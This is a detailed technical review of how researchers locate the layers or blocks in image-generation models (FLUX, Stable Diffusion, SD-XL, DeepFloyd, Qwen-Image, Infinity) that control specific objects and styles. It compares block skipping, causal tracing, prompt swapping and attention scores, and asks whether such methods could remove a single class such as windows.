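The early reference point is FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 blocks. The first 19 use separate weights for text and picture, and the other 38 use the same weights for both. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, skipped each of the 57 in turn. They used 64 prompts, most of them built around one main object, and generated each picture with and without the block from the same random start. DINOv2, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, measured how similar the two pictures were. The "vitality" of a block is

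vitality = 1 − average similarity,

so a block scores close to 0 if skipping it hardly changes the picture.

Without block 0, the model produced pure noise. Removing block 18 changed the picture's overall structure and the identity of its subject. Removing block 56, the last one, affected texture and fine detail. Skipping block 5 or block 52 made only minor differences.

In the supplement to the 2025 conference version, Avrahami and colleagues list ten vital blocks: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. Eight of these stayed in the top ten under all four similarity measures they tried. In Stable Diffusion 3, a smaller but similar model, the vital blocks were 0, 7, 8 and 9. Skipping block 0 again gave noise, and skipping any of the other three severely distorted the picture. None of these descriptions involves one kind of object disappearing from an otherwise unchanged scene.

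#### Early, middle and late blocks

Newer studies mostly agree that the first blocks are indispensable. *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares skipping a block with compressing it, without any retraining. It measures the effect by CMMD, a distance between two sets of pictures used much like FID, divided by the number of parameters saved. Skipping a block averaged 1.18, with a spread of 3.36, and compressing one averaged 0.23, with a spread of 0.65. A spread almost three times the average suggests that skipping a few blocks caused most of the damage, and skipping the early ones was catastrophic.

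Li, Yang and colleagues (*TexTailor*, 2026) ran a larger test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (38 blocks), FLUX.1-dev and Qwen Image (60 blocks). They removed one block at a time and generated pictures for 633 prompts about colours, shapes and positions, with five random starts. They had a vision-language model answer questions about whether each picture matched its prompt, and used DINOv2 and CLIP to compare the altered pictures with the originals.

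Removing one of the first six blocks or one of the last few did the most harm. Removing a middle block usually made little difference, with exceptions such as block 18 in FLUX. Block 18 is the last one with separate weights for text and image, and Li and colleagues suggest that the change in design after it may explain its importance. Removing a block generally harmed Qwen Image less than the other two models.

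They also kept each block but replaced its text input with zeros, which usually did more harm than removing the block. One plausible reason is that a skipped block still passes on the text it received, just as the value of 5.0 survived in the earlier example. A block given zeros still acts on them, and they are an unusual input, so its output may be disrupted.

*Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning Diffusion Transformers via Dynamic Patch Sampling and Block Skipping* (2026) concludes that a model's middle blocks matter most for keeping the identity of a picture's subject. The experiment masked the attention between picture and text in the first *n* and last *m* blocks, and measured how far the subject drifted. The drift increased once *n* passed about 23 in FLUX and about 8 in SANA, another diffusion transformer.

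That does not directly contradict *TexTailor*, since masking attention leaves the rest of the block running and identity is only one aspect of a picture. The masks also accumulate, so at *n* = 24 the connection is masked in 24 blocks, and the drift may come from their combined effect as much as from the latest block.

#### Why one missing block often matters so little

Some blocks add very little. *NanoFLUX* (2026), a project to shrink FLUX for mobile phones, compares each block's input with its output. In a long run of the blocks that share weights between text and picture, the similarity was above 0.85 for the picture and above 0.9 for the text, where 1 means that the input and output point in exactly the same direction. The project merged 15 of these blocks into one by averaging their weights, which worked better than deleting them. The merging was part of training a smaller model to imitate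 a larger one, so it does not show that the original model would still work without the 15 blocks.

Results from smaller removals support the same conclusion. *HierarchicalPrune* (2025) removes either a whole block or one component inside it from fast versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. In FLUX's shared-weight blocks, removing a single component barely changed the final picture.

When one block is disturbed, others may compensate. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared disturbing single FLUX blocks with removing many at once. When they disturbed any one of blocks 1 to 18, the pictures kept the content the prompt asked for, such as the words "hello world". When they removed all 18, the pictures still looked plausible but no longer followed the prompt. The model also withstood a disturbance to any one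 of the later blocks except the last, but not the removal of all the intermediate ones.

Adding even mild noise to the text part of the first block (block 0) produced plausible pictures that did not reliably match the prompt. Skipping the last block spoiled colours and fine textures but mostly preserved the content, much as Avrahami and colleagues had found.

Yang, Li and colleagues describe blocks 1 to 18 as individually interchangeable, yet Avrahami and colleagues found block 18 to be vital. They may disagree partly because they measured different things. If the prompt is "a photo of a person" and skipping a block produces a different person, the picture still follows the prompt but no longer resembles the original. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because *TexTailor* also checks pictures against their prompts and still reports a marked drop at block 18. "Interchangeable" is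 probably too strong for that block. The evidence for compensation also comes mostly from looking at example pictures, without a count of how often the content survived.

#### Would anyone have noticed missing windows?

These experiments could have missed a block that controls windows, since none of them counted the pixels of one class before and after the change. A similarity score for the whole picture would fall if the windows vanished, but it would also fall if the camera angle changed. If few of the prompts produced windows, losing them might barely change the average score.

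The questions in *TexTailor* come closer, because they concern named objects. For colours, however, the vision-language model is instructed to answer "No" both when an object has the wrong colour and when it is not visible. A window that turned from white to green would get the same answer as one that disappeared.

There is still reason to doubt that skipping a block would remove only windows. The segmentation network that Bau and colleagues used in 2018 distinguishes 336 classes of object, and FLUX has only 57 blocks, so the classes cannot each have their own. Windows could have one, but every block processes every patch of the picture, including the walls and furniture, so that block's contribution would have to matter for windows and hardly at all for anything else.

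Removing many blocks together does not solve this problem. When Yang, Li and colleagues removed all the intermediate blocks, the model produced a plausible picture of something the prompt had not asked for. If the prompt asked for a bedroom with large windows, the picture might well have no windows, but it might not show a bedroom either.

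## Restoring one layer at a time after corrupting the prompt

Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, then restores one layer and checks whether the object comes back, whereas skipping a block tests whether the picture can do without it. The technique comes from research on language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used it to look for the parts of a network that produce its factual answers. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted it to Stable Diffusion, an early public diffusion model, in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used version 1.4, though they call it 1.5 in their 2024 follow-up.

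### Three runs

Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which comes from CLIP, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. Its U-Net uses those lists as it removes noise from the picture. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in the U-Net: 26 in the part that shrinks the picture, 5 in the middle and 39 in the part that enlarges it again. Sixteen of these are cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt.

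For a prompt such as "a photo of a cat in a room", the procedure is:

1. Clean run: generate the picture normally and save the layers' outputs.
2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the numbers that stand for "cat" and generate again. The picture should no longer show a cat.
3. Restored run: repeat the corrupted run, but at every denoising step overwrite one layer's output with the saved version from the clean run.

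If the cat returns in the third run, that layer's saved output was enough to bring it back. The experimenters then repeat the third run for each of the other layers.

The noise has to be strong enough to make the model fail, or there is nothing to restore. The GPT experiments used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the numbers that represent tokens, with ten noise samples per test. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a language model can still produce the right answer with slightly weaker noise. They prefer to corrupt a prompt by swapping in a different word.

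### Scoring a restored layer

Basu and colleagues measure a layer's indirect effect, so called because the repair acts through an intermediate part of the network and not through the prompt itself:

indirect effect = |CLIP score of the restored picture − CLIP score of the corrupted picture|.

The scores for the corrupted and restored pictures both compare the picture with the original prompt. The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer is restored, so in practice the comparison between layers uses only the restored picture's score. This also avoids a flaw in the formula, which would rate a layer higher for making the picture fit the prompt worse.

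The formula doesn't show how much of the damage a layer repaired. *Where To Look?* (2026), which applies causal tracing to networks that interpret images, divides by the total damage:

share recovered = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the clean picture scored 0.30, the corrupted one 0.20 and the restored one 0.27, the indirect effect would be 0.07, or 70 per cent of the drop caused by the corruption. If the clean picture had scored only 0.27, the same indirect effect would be a full recovery.

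To decide which layers count as "causal", Basu and colleagues had people judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute (objects, style, colour and action). They kept the layers that restored the attribute for all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP score, and used the lowest average as the cutoff for the full set of prompts. A layer just under the cutoff might still restore much of the object.

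### Why restoring is not the reverse of removing

In the earlier toy circuit, whether C produces a window depends on A and B. Suppose the noise has disabled both.

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted network | Remove A from the healthy network |
|---|---|---|
| C needs either A or B | window returns | window stays |
| C needs both A and B | no window | window disappears |

Causal tracing would pick out A in the first circuit, where removing A does nothing, and miss it in the second, where no window can appear without it. Joshi and colleagues likewise say that copying activations between runs can show that a part is sufficient to change the output, but not that it is necessary. Real backup parts are often only partial substitutes. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a language model in which backup parts compensated for about 70 per cent of what was lost, so removing A from a real version of the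 first circuit might still have a visible effect.

A layer's saved output also contains the results of the layers before it. In the extreme case, restoring the final output restores the whole answer, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* notes. A late layer can therefore score well without doing anything specific to cats.

Diffusion models probably make this worse. Halfway through the clean run, the noisy picture already contains the rough shape of a cat, and every layer is processing that shape. If a layer's saved outputs come from that run, restoring them at every step copies the cat's shape into the corrupted run, even if that layer isn't where the word "cat" affects the picture.

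One of Basu and colleagues' own experiments fits this explanation. They replaced the entire caption with noise at every cross-attention layer after the one they restored, and in their examples, restoring a single layer in the downsampling half of the network still brought the right objects back. They interpret this as evidence that the layer's activations act as a signature for the object. They may be right, but the signature could be a partly formed picture of the object. Restoring the layer only during the first few steps, before the image contains much of the object to copy, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

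### Many layers in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

The object prompts combined seven settings with 24 everyday things, such as a bed, a vase and a microwave, but not windows. Basu and colleagues found layers that could restore the object in many parts of the U-Net, most densely in the upsampling path. This may be partly because those layers are closest to the output.

Restoring the first self-attention layer, which passes information between parts of the picture, brought back an artist's style but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back actions, such as a tiger running, but not style, objects or colours. When the first cross-attention layer was restored, the main object was still missing.

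Basu and colleagues were surprised that cross-attention layers mattered so little, since the prompt enters the model there. The design of the test may explain the result. Each of the 16 cross-attention layers receives the prompt separately, so restoring one leaves the other 15 with a corrupted word. If the object depends on several of these layers together, restoring only one won't bring it back.

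The follow-up paper, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), points out that each of the layers that restored objects can do so independently. It concludes that an edit to the U-Net would have to change all of these layers. This resembles the "either A or B" circuit, and it gives no reason to expect that switching off just one of them would delete the object.

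In the text encoder, by contrast, only one of the 24 layers brought the picture back when restored. This was the first self-attention layer, and restoring it worked only at the last token of the subject. Its early position may help, because by the later layers the corrupted word has already affected other tokens.

An earlier token can matter more than the last one. *Follow the Flow* (2025) copied token representations between prompts and found that one or two tokens usually hold most of the information about an item. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge, and the other tokens were mostly unnecessary.

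### An edit at the single text-encoder layer

Basu and colleagues used this result to build an editing method, Diff-QuickFix. It changes one matrix, the last step of the first self-attention layer. Suppose the aim is to turn R2D2 into a generic robot. Let *k* be what the matrix receives at the last subject token of a prompt about R2D2, and *v* what the original matrix *W*₀ produces for the matching prompt about a robot. The new matrix *W* minimises

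Σ |*Wk*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ|² + λ|*W* − *W*₀|²,

where the sum runs over pairs of prompts. The first term pulls the output for R2D2 towards the output for a robot, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

*W* = (λ*W*₀ + Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)(λ*I* + Σ *k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

This needs no training pictures and takes under a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods of the time.

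With just one pair of prompts, the solution simplifies. For any input *q*,

*Wq* = *W*₀*q* + (*v* − *W*₀*k*) × (*k*·*q*) / (λ + |*k*|²).

If *q* is the R2D2 input itself, its output moves most of the way to the robot's when λ is small. When λ is a ninth of |*k*|², the output moves 90 per cent of the way. The output for an input at right angles to *k* does not change, and the output for an input somewhat like *k* moves a little. The edit can therefore leave unrelated words alone, but it can also miss a prompt that leads to the same object through different words.

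The team tested five objects: cats, Grumpy Cat, Nemo, R2D2 and Snoopy. The edit lowered the CLIP score between the pictures and the erased object by an amount comparable to fine-tuning. Prompts for R2D2 produced generic robots. The same edit at the encoder's other self-attention layers changed the pictures little, which is some evidence that the traced layer was a good choice. A single edit could also remove all five objects and five artists' styles together. The object scores appear only in charts, but the text reports that a separate edit removing 50 artists' styles lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.21 (29 to 21 on the 100-point scale).

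After Basu and colleagues used Diff-QuickFix to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the Eiffel Tower still appeared when a prompt mentioned the scenery of Paris. They had not changed the U-Net, which could still generate the tower. Diff-QuickFix mostly changes what the model generates in response to a name. Applied to "window", it might well affect images of "a room with a large window", but there is little reason to expect it to remove the windows from images of "a sunny bedroom".

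### The same test on newer models

In 2024, Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on other models, including SD-XL (a larger successor to Stable Diffusion) and DeepFloyd (whose text encoder is the language model T5).

| Model | Text encoder | Single causal layer in the encoder? | Causal layers in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | one CLIP encoder | yes | many |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | one larger CLIP encoder | yes | many |
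| SD-XL | two CLIP-type encoders | no | about 5% |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | no | no strong ones |

The paper suggests that the single layer exists only when a model uses one CLIP encoder and no other text encoder. This fits the table, but SD-XL and DeepFloyd also differ from the older models in many other ways.

The two failures may also have different causes. In a CLIP encoder of this kind, each token takes in only the tokens before it, so the last token of a phrase is the first that can combine all of it. T5 tokens take in the words on both sides, and Basu and colleagues note that later tokens then hold essential information as well. This difference would not explain the failure in SD-XL, whose encoders are of the CLIP type. The test itself could be the problem there. If the noise corrupts the word in both encoders, restoring a layer in one leaves the other corrupted. Each encoder might have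 its own important layer that tracing one layer at a time would miss. An easy check would be to restore the first self-attention layer in both encoders together.

A location found in one model may therefore not hold in another. It held from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1, even though the encoder grew from 24 layers to 46, but not for SD-XL. Applying Diff-QuickFix to DeepFloyd because it worked on Stable Diffusion would edit a layer that has no special status in DeepFloyd.

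In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for the layers that control lettering in a picture, such as the words on a sign. In Stable Diffusion 3 they copied text activations from a run with a different word, and in SD-XL and DeepFloyd they gave the chosen layer a different prompt. Neither method uses noise. The important layers were layers 55 to 57 of 70 cross-attention layers in SD-XL, layer 17 of 22 in DeepFloyd and layer 10 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. That is about four-fifths of the way through the first two models but only about two-fifths of the way through the third, so the search worked on all three but had to be repeated for each. The clear result for lettering in DeepFloyd also suggests that earlier tests may have found no strong causal layers in its U-Net partly because they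 used noise.

Coarse-to-fine autoregressive models also need a different search method. Jiang and colleagues report that layer-by-layer methods from diffusion models locate concepts poorly in these models because the methods do not account for the scale at which a concept appears.

The wording of a prompt can also change which layer the method identifies within the same model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a language model's association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three sentences the model completed. This example covers only one fact, and in a language model rather than an image generator. But Basu and colleagues used a single sentence pattern for all their object prompts, so their results do not rule out a similar effect.

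Running a removal test alongside the restoration test would strengthen the evidence for any of these locations. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) offers a toolkit that does both on diffusion models. When *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) removed everything that block 18 of FLUX.1 adds to the picture, the target concept, such as a season or facial expression, disappeared. But Avrahami and colleagues found that removing block 18 also changes a picture's overall structure, so the loss of one concept does not show that the block is specific to it.

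### Objects that the prompt does not mention

Causal tracing starts by corrupting a word in the prompt. Many windows have no corresponding word, because they appear in a picture of a bedroom whether or not the prompt asks for them.

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied details that a prompt leaves open. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", had a classifier label the results, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict each label from each layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the labels were easier to predict from activations after self-attention layers than from those after cross-attention layers.

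To test whether the self-attention layers affect the outcome, they also shifted the activations in two to four of those layers. For gender, this reduced the distance to the target mix from 0.564 to 0.087, where 0 is an exact match. Their main tests covered gender, age and race. If unprompted windows behave the same way, the self-attention layers would be the ones to examine, and a search limited to cross-attention would miss them.

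## Giving chosen layers a prompt that omits the object

Prompt swapping gives a few chosen layers a neutral prompt that omits the object, while most layers receive the original prompt, to test whether the object disappears. Causal tracing instead starts by damaging the word for the object throughout the network, then repairs one layer.

### Two prompts in one network

Normally every cross-attention layer in a model receives the same encoded prompt, but each layer can be given a different one. An experimenter can generate "a cat on a beach", then repeat the run from the same random start with two of the sixteen layers receiving "an animal on a beach". Every layer still runs with its trained weights, and those two layers still receive ordinary text. This makes the swap gentler than replacing a block's text input with zeros, which usually harmed a diffusion transformer's pictures more than removing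 the block did.

The design also helps explain why restoring one cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion did not bring objects back. If these layers have little effect on objects, changing the text in two of them should not remove the cat.

However, a neutral prompt both withholds "cat" and supplies "animal". The cat may vanish because the layers no longer pass it on, or because they now push the picture towards something else. This push probably gets stronger as the replacement becomes more specific. Swapping in "a dog on a beach" tests whether two layers can turn a cat into a dog, which might be possible even if the model could still draw a cat without those layers.

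### Searching through neighbouring layers

Basu and colleagues used this design in LocoGen, a search method from their 2024 follow-up. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, and there are about 12.1 million ways to choose five of them, which makes it difficult to test every set. LocoGen tests only sets of neighbouring layers (1 to 5, 2 to 6 and so on), which leaves 66. In general, it tests *M* − *m* + 1 sets of *m* layers in a model with *M* layers.

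For each set of layers, Basu and colleagues generate pictures from a list of prompts, feeding altered text to the chosen layers, and compute the average CLIP score between the pictures and the original prompts. For objects, they keep the set with the lowest average, because a low score suggests that the object is gone. They also look for the smallest *m* that brings the average below a threshold. General damage to a picture lowers the CLIP score too, and the search does not penalise it.

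The way these models use a prompt may help to explain why a few layers can have a large effect. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

combined prediction = ε(prompt) + α[ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)].

The swap changes only ε(prompt). If it shifts that prediction by δ, the combined prediction shifts by (1 + α)δ, or 7δ when α is 6.

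LocoGen found these locations:

| Model | Layers for objects | Layers for artists' styles |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | two, starting at layer 6 | two, starting at layer 8 |
| OpenJourney | two, starting at layer 6 | two, starting at layer 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | three, starting at layer 8 | three, starting at layer 8 |
| SD-XL | five of 70, starting at layer 15 | three of 70, starting at layer 45 |
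| DeepFloyd | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

The result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that cross-attention matters for objects. Restoring one layer at a time may have failed because the object needed text from both layers.

OpenJourney, a fine-tuned model with much the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.5, has its object layers in the same locations. Basu and colleagues infer that the locations depend more on architecture than on training data, but inherited weights would also explain the match. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also has a similar U-Net, yet its object layers start elsewhere. Basu and colleagues suggest that its different text encoder may be the reason.

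In DeepFloyd, the location varied with the prompt. The layers for "the British Monarch" started at layer 6 and those for "the President of the United States" at layer 12. Van Gogh's style started at layer 12 and Monet's at layer 16. A location found with one prompt is therefore unreliable for another, even in the same model.

#### How much of the object went?

These tests used cats, Nemo, Snoopy and R2D2. The altered layers received "dog" for cats and Snoopy, "fish" for Nemo and "robot" for R2D2. A successful swap therefore still left an object in the picture. For cats, the replacement was another specific animal instead of a neutral term.

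Five people rated 132 pairs of pictures on how far the swap had changed the relevant feature, from 1 (no change) to 5. Basu and colleagues report that the swap worked in 92.58 per cent of cases, but they count any rating of 2 or more as a success. For objects, a 5 meant that a different object had replaced the original, and only 39.4 per cent of the object ratings were 5s. The object pairs covered three prompts, three random starts and four models, so if everyone rated every pair, 71 of 180 ratings were 5s. Another 14 were 1s, meaning that the original object was still there.

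Basu and colleagues also edited the weights of the located layers to make the changes permanent. This worked slightly less well for objects than Diff-QuickFix, their earlier edit to the text encoder. They explain that the new edit changes some of an object's characteristic features rather than the whole object, which is enough to remove a trademarked look. It would be less useful for windows, because changing a window's style would not remove it.

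For artists' styles, they also switched off individual neurons within the located layers. They compared each neuron's activity on prompts with and without the artist's name, ranked the neurons by the size of the difference, and switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 of 1,280. Switching off more neurons weakened the style further but also lowered the quality of the pictures. The method resembles switching off channels in a GAN, but they tested it only on styles.

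### Scoring the blocks of a diffusion transformer

LocoGen has to generate a new batch of pictures for every set of layers it tests. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this search with a score calculated while the model generates ordinary pictures.

The score comes from the attention calculation. For each patch of the picture, an attention layer gives every word a weight. Each word also has a value, which is a list of numbers, and the patch takes in the values in proportion to the weights. The layer does this several times in parallel, in parts called heads, and adds up the results. The contribution of word *j* to patch *i* is

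contribution = ‖Σₕ *a*ᵢⱼʰ *v*ⱼʰ *W*ʰ‖,

where *a*ᵢⱼʰ is the weight in head *h*, *v*ⱼʰ is the word's value in that head, *W*ʰ is the head's output matrix, and ‖·‖ is the length of the resulting list of numbers. The weight itself depends on how well the patch's query *q* matches the word's key *k*, compared with all the other words:

*a*ᵢⱼʰ = exp(*q*ᵢʰ·*k*ⱼʰ/√*d*) / Σᵣ exp(*q*ᵢʰ·*k*ᵣʰ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query.

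The weight alone could mislead, because a word's contribution also depends on the length of its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has one head and that a patch gives "the" a weight of 0.6 and "cat" a weight of 0.2. If their values have lengths of 0.5 and 4 after the output matrix, "the" contributes 0.3 and "cat" contributes 0.8. When there are several heads, their contributions are added before the length is measured, so two heads pointing in opposite directions cancel out.

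For each block, Zarei and colleagues average the contribution of the target's words over all patches, prompts and random starts to get a score. They then test the *K* highest-scoring blocks by giving them a neutral prompt and checking whether the target disappears.

In PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention layers, the swap works as it does in Stable Diffusion. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so Zarei and colleagues run it twice, once with each prompt, and copy the text part of the neutral run into the chosen blocks of the original run. Results are harder to interpret in FLUX because each block updates the text and passes it on. Unless the original text is restored for the next block, the neutral text may affect more blocks than the experimenter chose. A small *K* could then make the information look more concentrated than it is.

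#### Landmarks and animals

The test prompts covered artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and nudity or violence. In FLUX, altering only two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters.

Zarei and colleagues also used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to score whether the target was still in the picture. As they altered more blocks in FLUX, the score fell much further for characters, landmarks and celebrities than for animals. They conclude that FLUX's knowledge of animals is spread over more blocks.

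The same result could arise if animals are easier to recognise after some information is lost. A buffalo can vary a good deal and still be a buffalo, but a tower with a different shape is no longer the Eiffel Tower. Losing the same amount of information could therefore remove the landmark and leave the animal, even if both depended on the same number of blocks.

Under either explanation, windows are probably more like animals than landmarks. They come in many shapes, most of which still count as windows. Removing them from FLUX might take more blocks than removing one famous building, although Zarei and colleagues did not test windows.

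How widely the target information is spread across blocks also varies between models and between targets of the same kind. It was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In PixArt-α, altering four of the 28 blocks was enough for about 80 per cent of artists, but Picasso's style typically took six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve.

#### Does the score find the best blocks?

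Zarei and colleagues compared their attention score with an exhaustive search on PixArt-α, using artists' styles. The search tried all 28 sets of six consecutive blocks, including sets that wrapped round from the last block to the first. The best set lowered the CLIP score by 0.0232. The six blocks with the highest attention scores lowered it by 0.0194, or 84 per cent as much, and finding them took about one twenty-eighth of the computation.

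Choosing blocks by attention score works well for a shortcut, but the search found a better set even though it was limited to neighbouring blocks, while the score allowed any six. A high score is therefore a reasonable basis for testing a block, but it doesn't prove that the block matters more than the others.

### When attention is a poor guide

Results from a newer model, Qwen-Image, are a stronger reason for caution. The model has 1,440 attention heads across 60 blocks. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on the prompts "An apple" and "A banana", then copied the activity of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run.

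The researchers turned the apple into a banana by copying about 18 per cent of all heads, starting with those that attended least to the prompt's words. When they started with the heads that attended most to those words, the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person, which is what the model generates from an empty prompt. This suggests that the heads that attend most to the prompt's words are not the ones that determine the object.

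They trace this to formatting tokens that the model adds after the user's prompt. On their account, the first block transfers the prompt's meaning to the picture. In the second block, the formatting tokens pick up the object's identity from the picture, and later blocks mostly get that identity from these tokens. A head deep in the network could therefore attend strongly to "apple" without much influence on the fruit.

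Switching heads off gave a similar result. During the last 80 per cent of the denoising steps, Li and colleagues switched off the 288 heads that attended most to the prompt's words. Accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what their prompts ask for, fell only from 76.1 to 75.5 per cent. Switching off 288 randomly chosen heads reduced it to 51.3 per cent. The test does not show that the 288 heads are unnecessary throughout, because they stayed on during the early steps, when the model determines the object.

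These findings do not overturn the results for FLUX and PixArt-α. Those models have no such formatting tokens. Zarei and colleagues also used a score that includes a word's value as well as its weight, and they checked their chosen blocks with swaps. The apple test used only one pair of objects and a fast version of Qwen-Image that Li and colleagues ran for a single step. Still, the test shows why an attention score needs a causal check, especially in a model with a different text encoder.

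### Layer, scale and position in autoregressive models

In coarse-to-fine autoregressive models, each layer runs at every scale and handles many positions in the picture at once, so a method can select scales and positions as well as layers. LoCo, a method by Jiang and colleagues, scores every combination of the three. Its score resembles the one for diffusion transformers, but it concatenates the heads' contributions before measuring the length, so opposite contributions do not cancel.

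They average the scores over many prompts for the same target and select the top 5 per cent of combinations. Only those combinations receive the neutral text, such as "a person" in place of "The Batman" in the snowy forest example.

Averaging over prompts works best when the target tends to appear in the same part of the picture. Batman is usually the main subject, but a window could be anywhere on a wall. Exact position may matter less than this suggests, because Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7 per cent of the signal they intercept comes from the first two scales, before the detailed layout exists. But they tested this on targets such as nudity, and a small window in the background might depend more on the later scales.

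#### Top, bottom and random positions

To check that the choice of positions matters, Jiang and colleagues compared the top 5 per cent with the bottom 5 per cent and with a random 5 per cent. They used 500 prompts and measured how well the pictures matched the target and the background separately. The results for Infinity-8B, one of their two image generators, were:

| Places altered | CLIP score for the target | CLIP score for the background |
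|---|---|---|
| none | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| bottom 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The bottom 5 per cent is a weak comparison, because those places took in almost nothing from the target's words. The random set is a stronger one. Altering it reduced the target score by 0.032, compared with 0.099 for the top 5 per cent, and damaged the background much more.

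That damage is surprising if the test used prompt swapping. The neutral prompt still mentions the snowy forest, so giving it to random places should do the forest little harm. The test may instead have used fine-tuning, which changes weights. Jiang and colleagues report the same target score, 0.185, when they compare their fine-tuned model with an exhaustive search. If this table also describes fine-tuning, it supports their choice of places but is weaker evidence about swapping.

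The selected places were fairly stable. For four targets (Van Gogh's style, Batman, nudity and the Eiffel Tower), the top 5 per cent had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 89.6 per cent across random starts and 83.7 per cent across prompts. Between different targets, the IoU was only 4.4 per cent, little more than the figure of about 2.6 per cent expected for two random selections of 5 per cent.

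But these four targets have little in common, so we can't tell from their low overlap whether windows would be separate from doors, curtains or daylight. Jiang and colleagues accept that closely related concepts may share places.

#### How many places, and how to choose them

Jiang and colleagues also varied how many places they chose and how they chose them. These experiments used fine-tuning to remove nudity, so they do not measure prompt swapping directly. The table lists the number of nudity detections on 4,703 prompts, followed by FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions.

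| Where training could change the model | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere (original model) | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| everywhere | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 |
| top 1% of places | 118 | 29.42 | 31.38 |
| top 3% | 88 | 29.68 | 31.24 |
| top 5% | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |
| top 10% | 59 | 32.14 | 29.88 |
| chosen by layer alone | 96 | 33.21 | 28.16 |
| chosen by scale alone | 159 | 48.24 | 26.85 |
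| chosen by layer and scale | 87 | 31.87 | 30.04 |

Changing the first 1 per cent of places removed 93 detections, while going from 5 to 10 per cent removed only 16 more. The effect is therefore concentrated in a small share of the places, but there is no clear cutoff. Even at 10 per cent, 59 detections remained, and the everyday pictures had begun to get worse. The default of 5 per cent is a compromise between removing the object and damaging other pictures, so it does not measure how much of the network the concept occupies.

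Choosing by layer alone was worse than the default on every measure. It left more nudity and did more damage to everyday pictures. In this model, whole layers seem too coarse a target for the popular idea of removing an object by altering a few of them, because the same layer also helps produce other content at other scales and positions.

#### Did the rest of the scene survive?

Jiang and colleagues' measurements on everyday captions do not support their strong claim that swapping the prompt at the selected places leaves unrelated parts of the scene "fully intact". When the version that needs no training was set up to remove nudity, the FID of Infinity-8B rose from 29.32 to 52.42 and its CLIP score fell from 31.40 to 28.03. The FID of HunyuanImage-3.0, their other image generator, rose from 26.35 to 48.32.

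The fine-tuned version of Infinity-8B had an FID of 29.90, close to the original's, but it left more nudity detections than the swap did (75 versus 55). The trade-off was the same for violence. The swap left 251 detections and had an FID of 46.24, while fine-tuning left 306 and had an FID of 30.12.

The choice of neutral prompt may explain part of the damage. Everyday captions rarely mention the target. If the neutral prompt were simply the caption with the target removed, "a dog on a sofa" would stay the same, and swapping it in would change nothing. Since the FID did change, the chosen layers probably received different text, perhaps a fixed phrase such as "a person", which omits the dog and the sofa.

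Swapping in a matched prompt might therefore preserve Batman's forest quite well, even though an always-on filter harms unrelated pictures. To use the matched version, someone would first have to detect the target in each prompt and write a suitable replacement.

### Windows that the prompt does not mention

Like causal tracing, prompt swapping fails when the prompt contains no word for windows. For "a sunny bedroom", the neutral prompt is identical to the original, so the swap has no effect. The attention scores also fail, because they sum the contributions of the target's words, and without those words every block scores zero.

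Replacing "bedroom" with "place" might remove the window, but it would probably remove the bed as well. An experimenter could instead find the important layers using "a bedroom with a large window", but those are the layers that pass on the word "window". A window that appears because the model associates bedrooms with windows might depend on the layers that pass on "bedroom", or on the parts that turn the initial noise into a room.

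Research on removing concepts has found related problems. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) gives the example of a model that avoids Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him but still reproduces it for "Starry Night". Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, point out that text-based methods can miss a target when the prompt invokes it through a related class. The word "bedroom" might similarly bring in windows.

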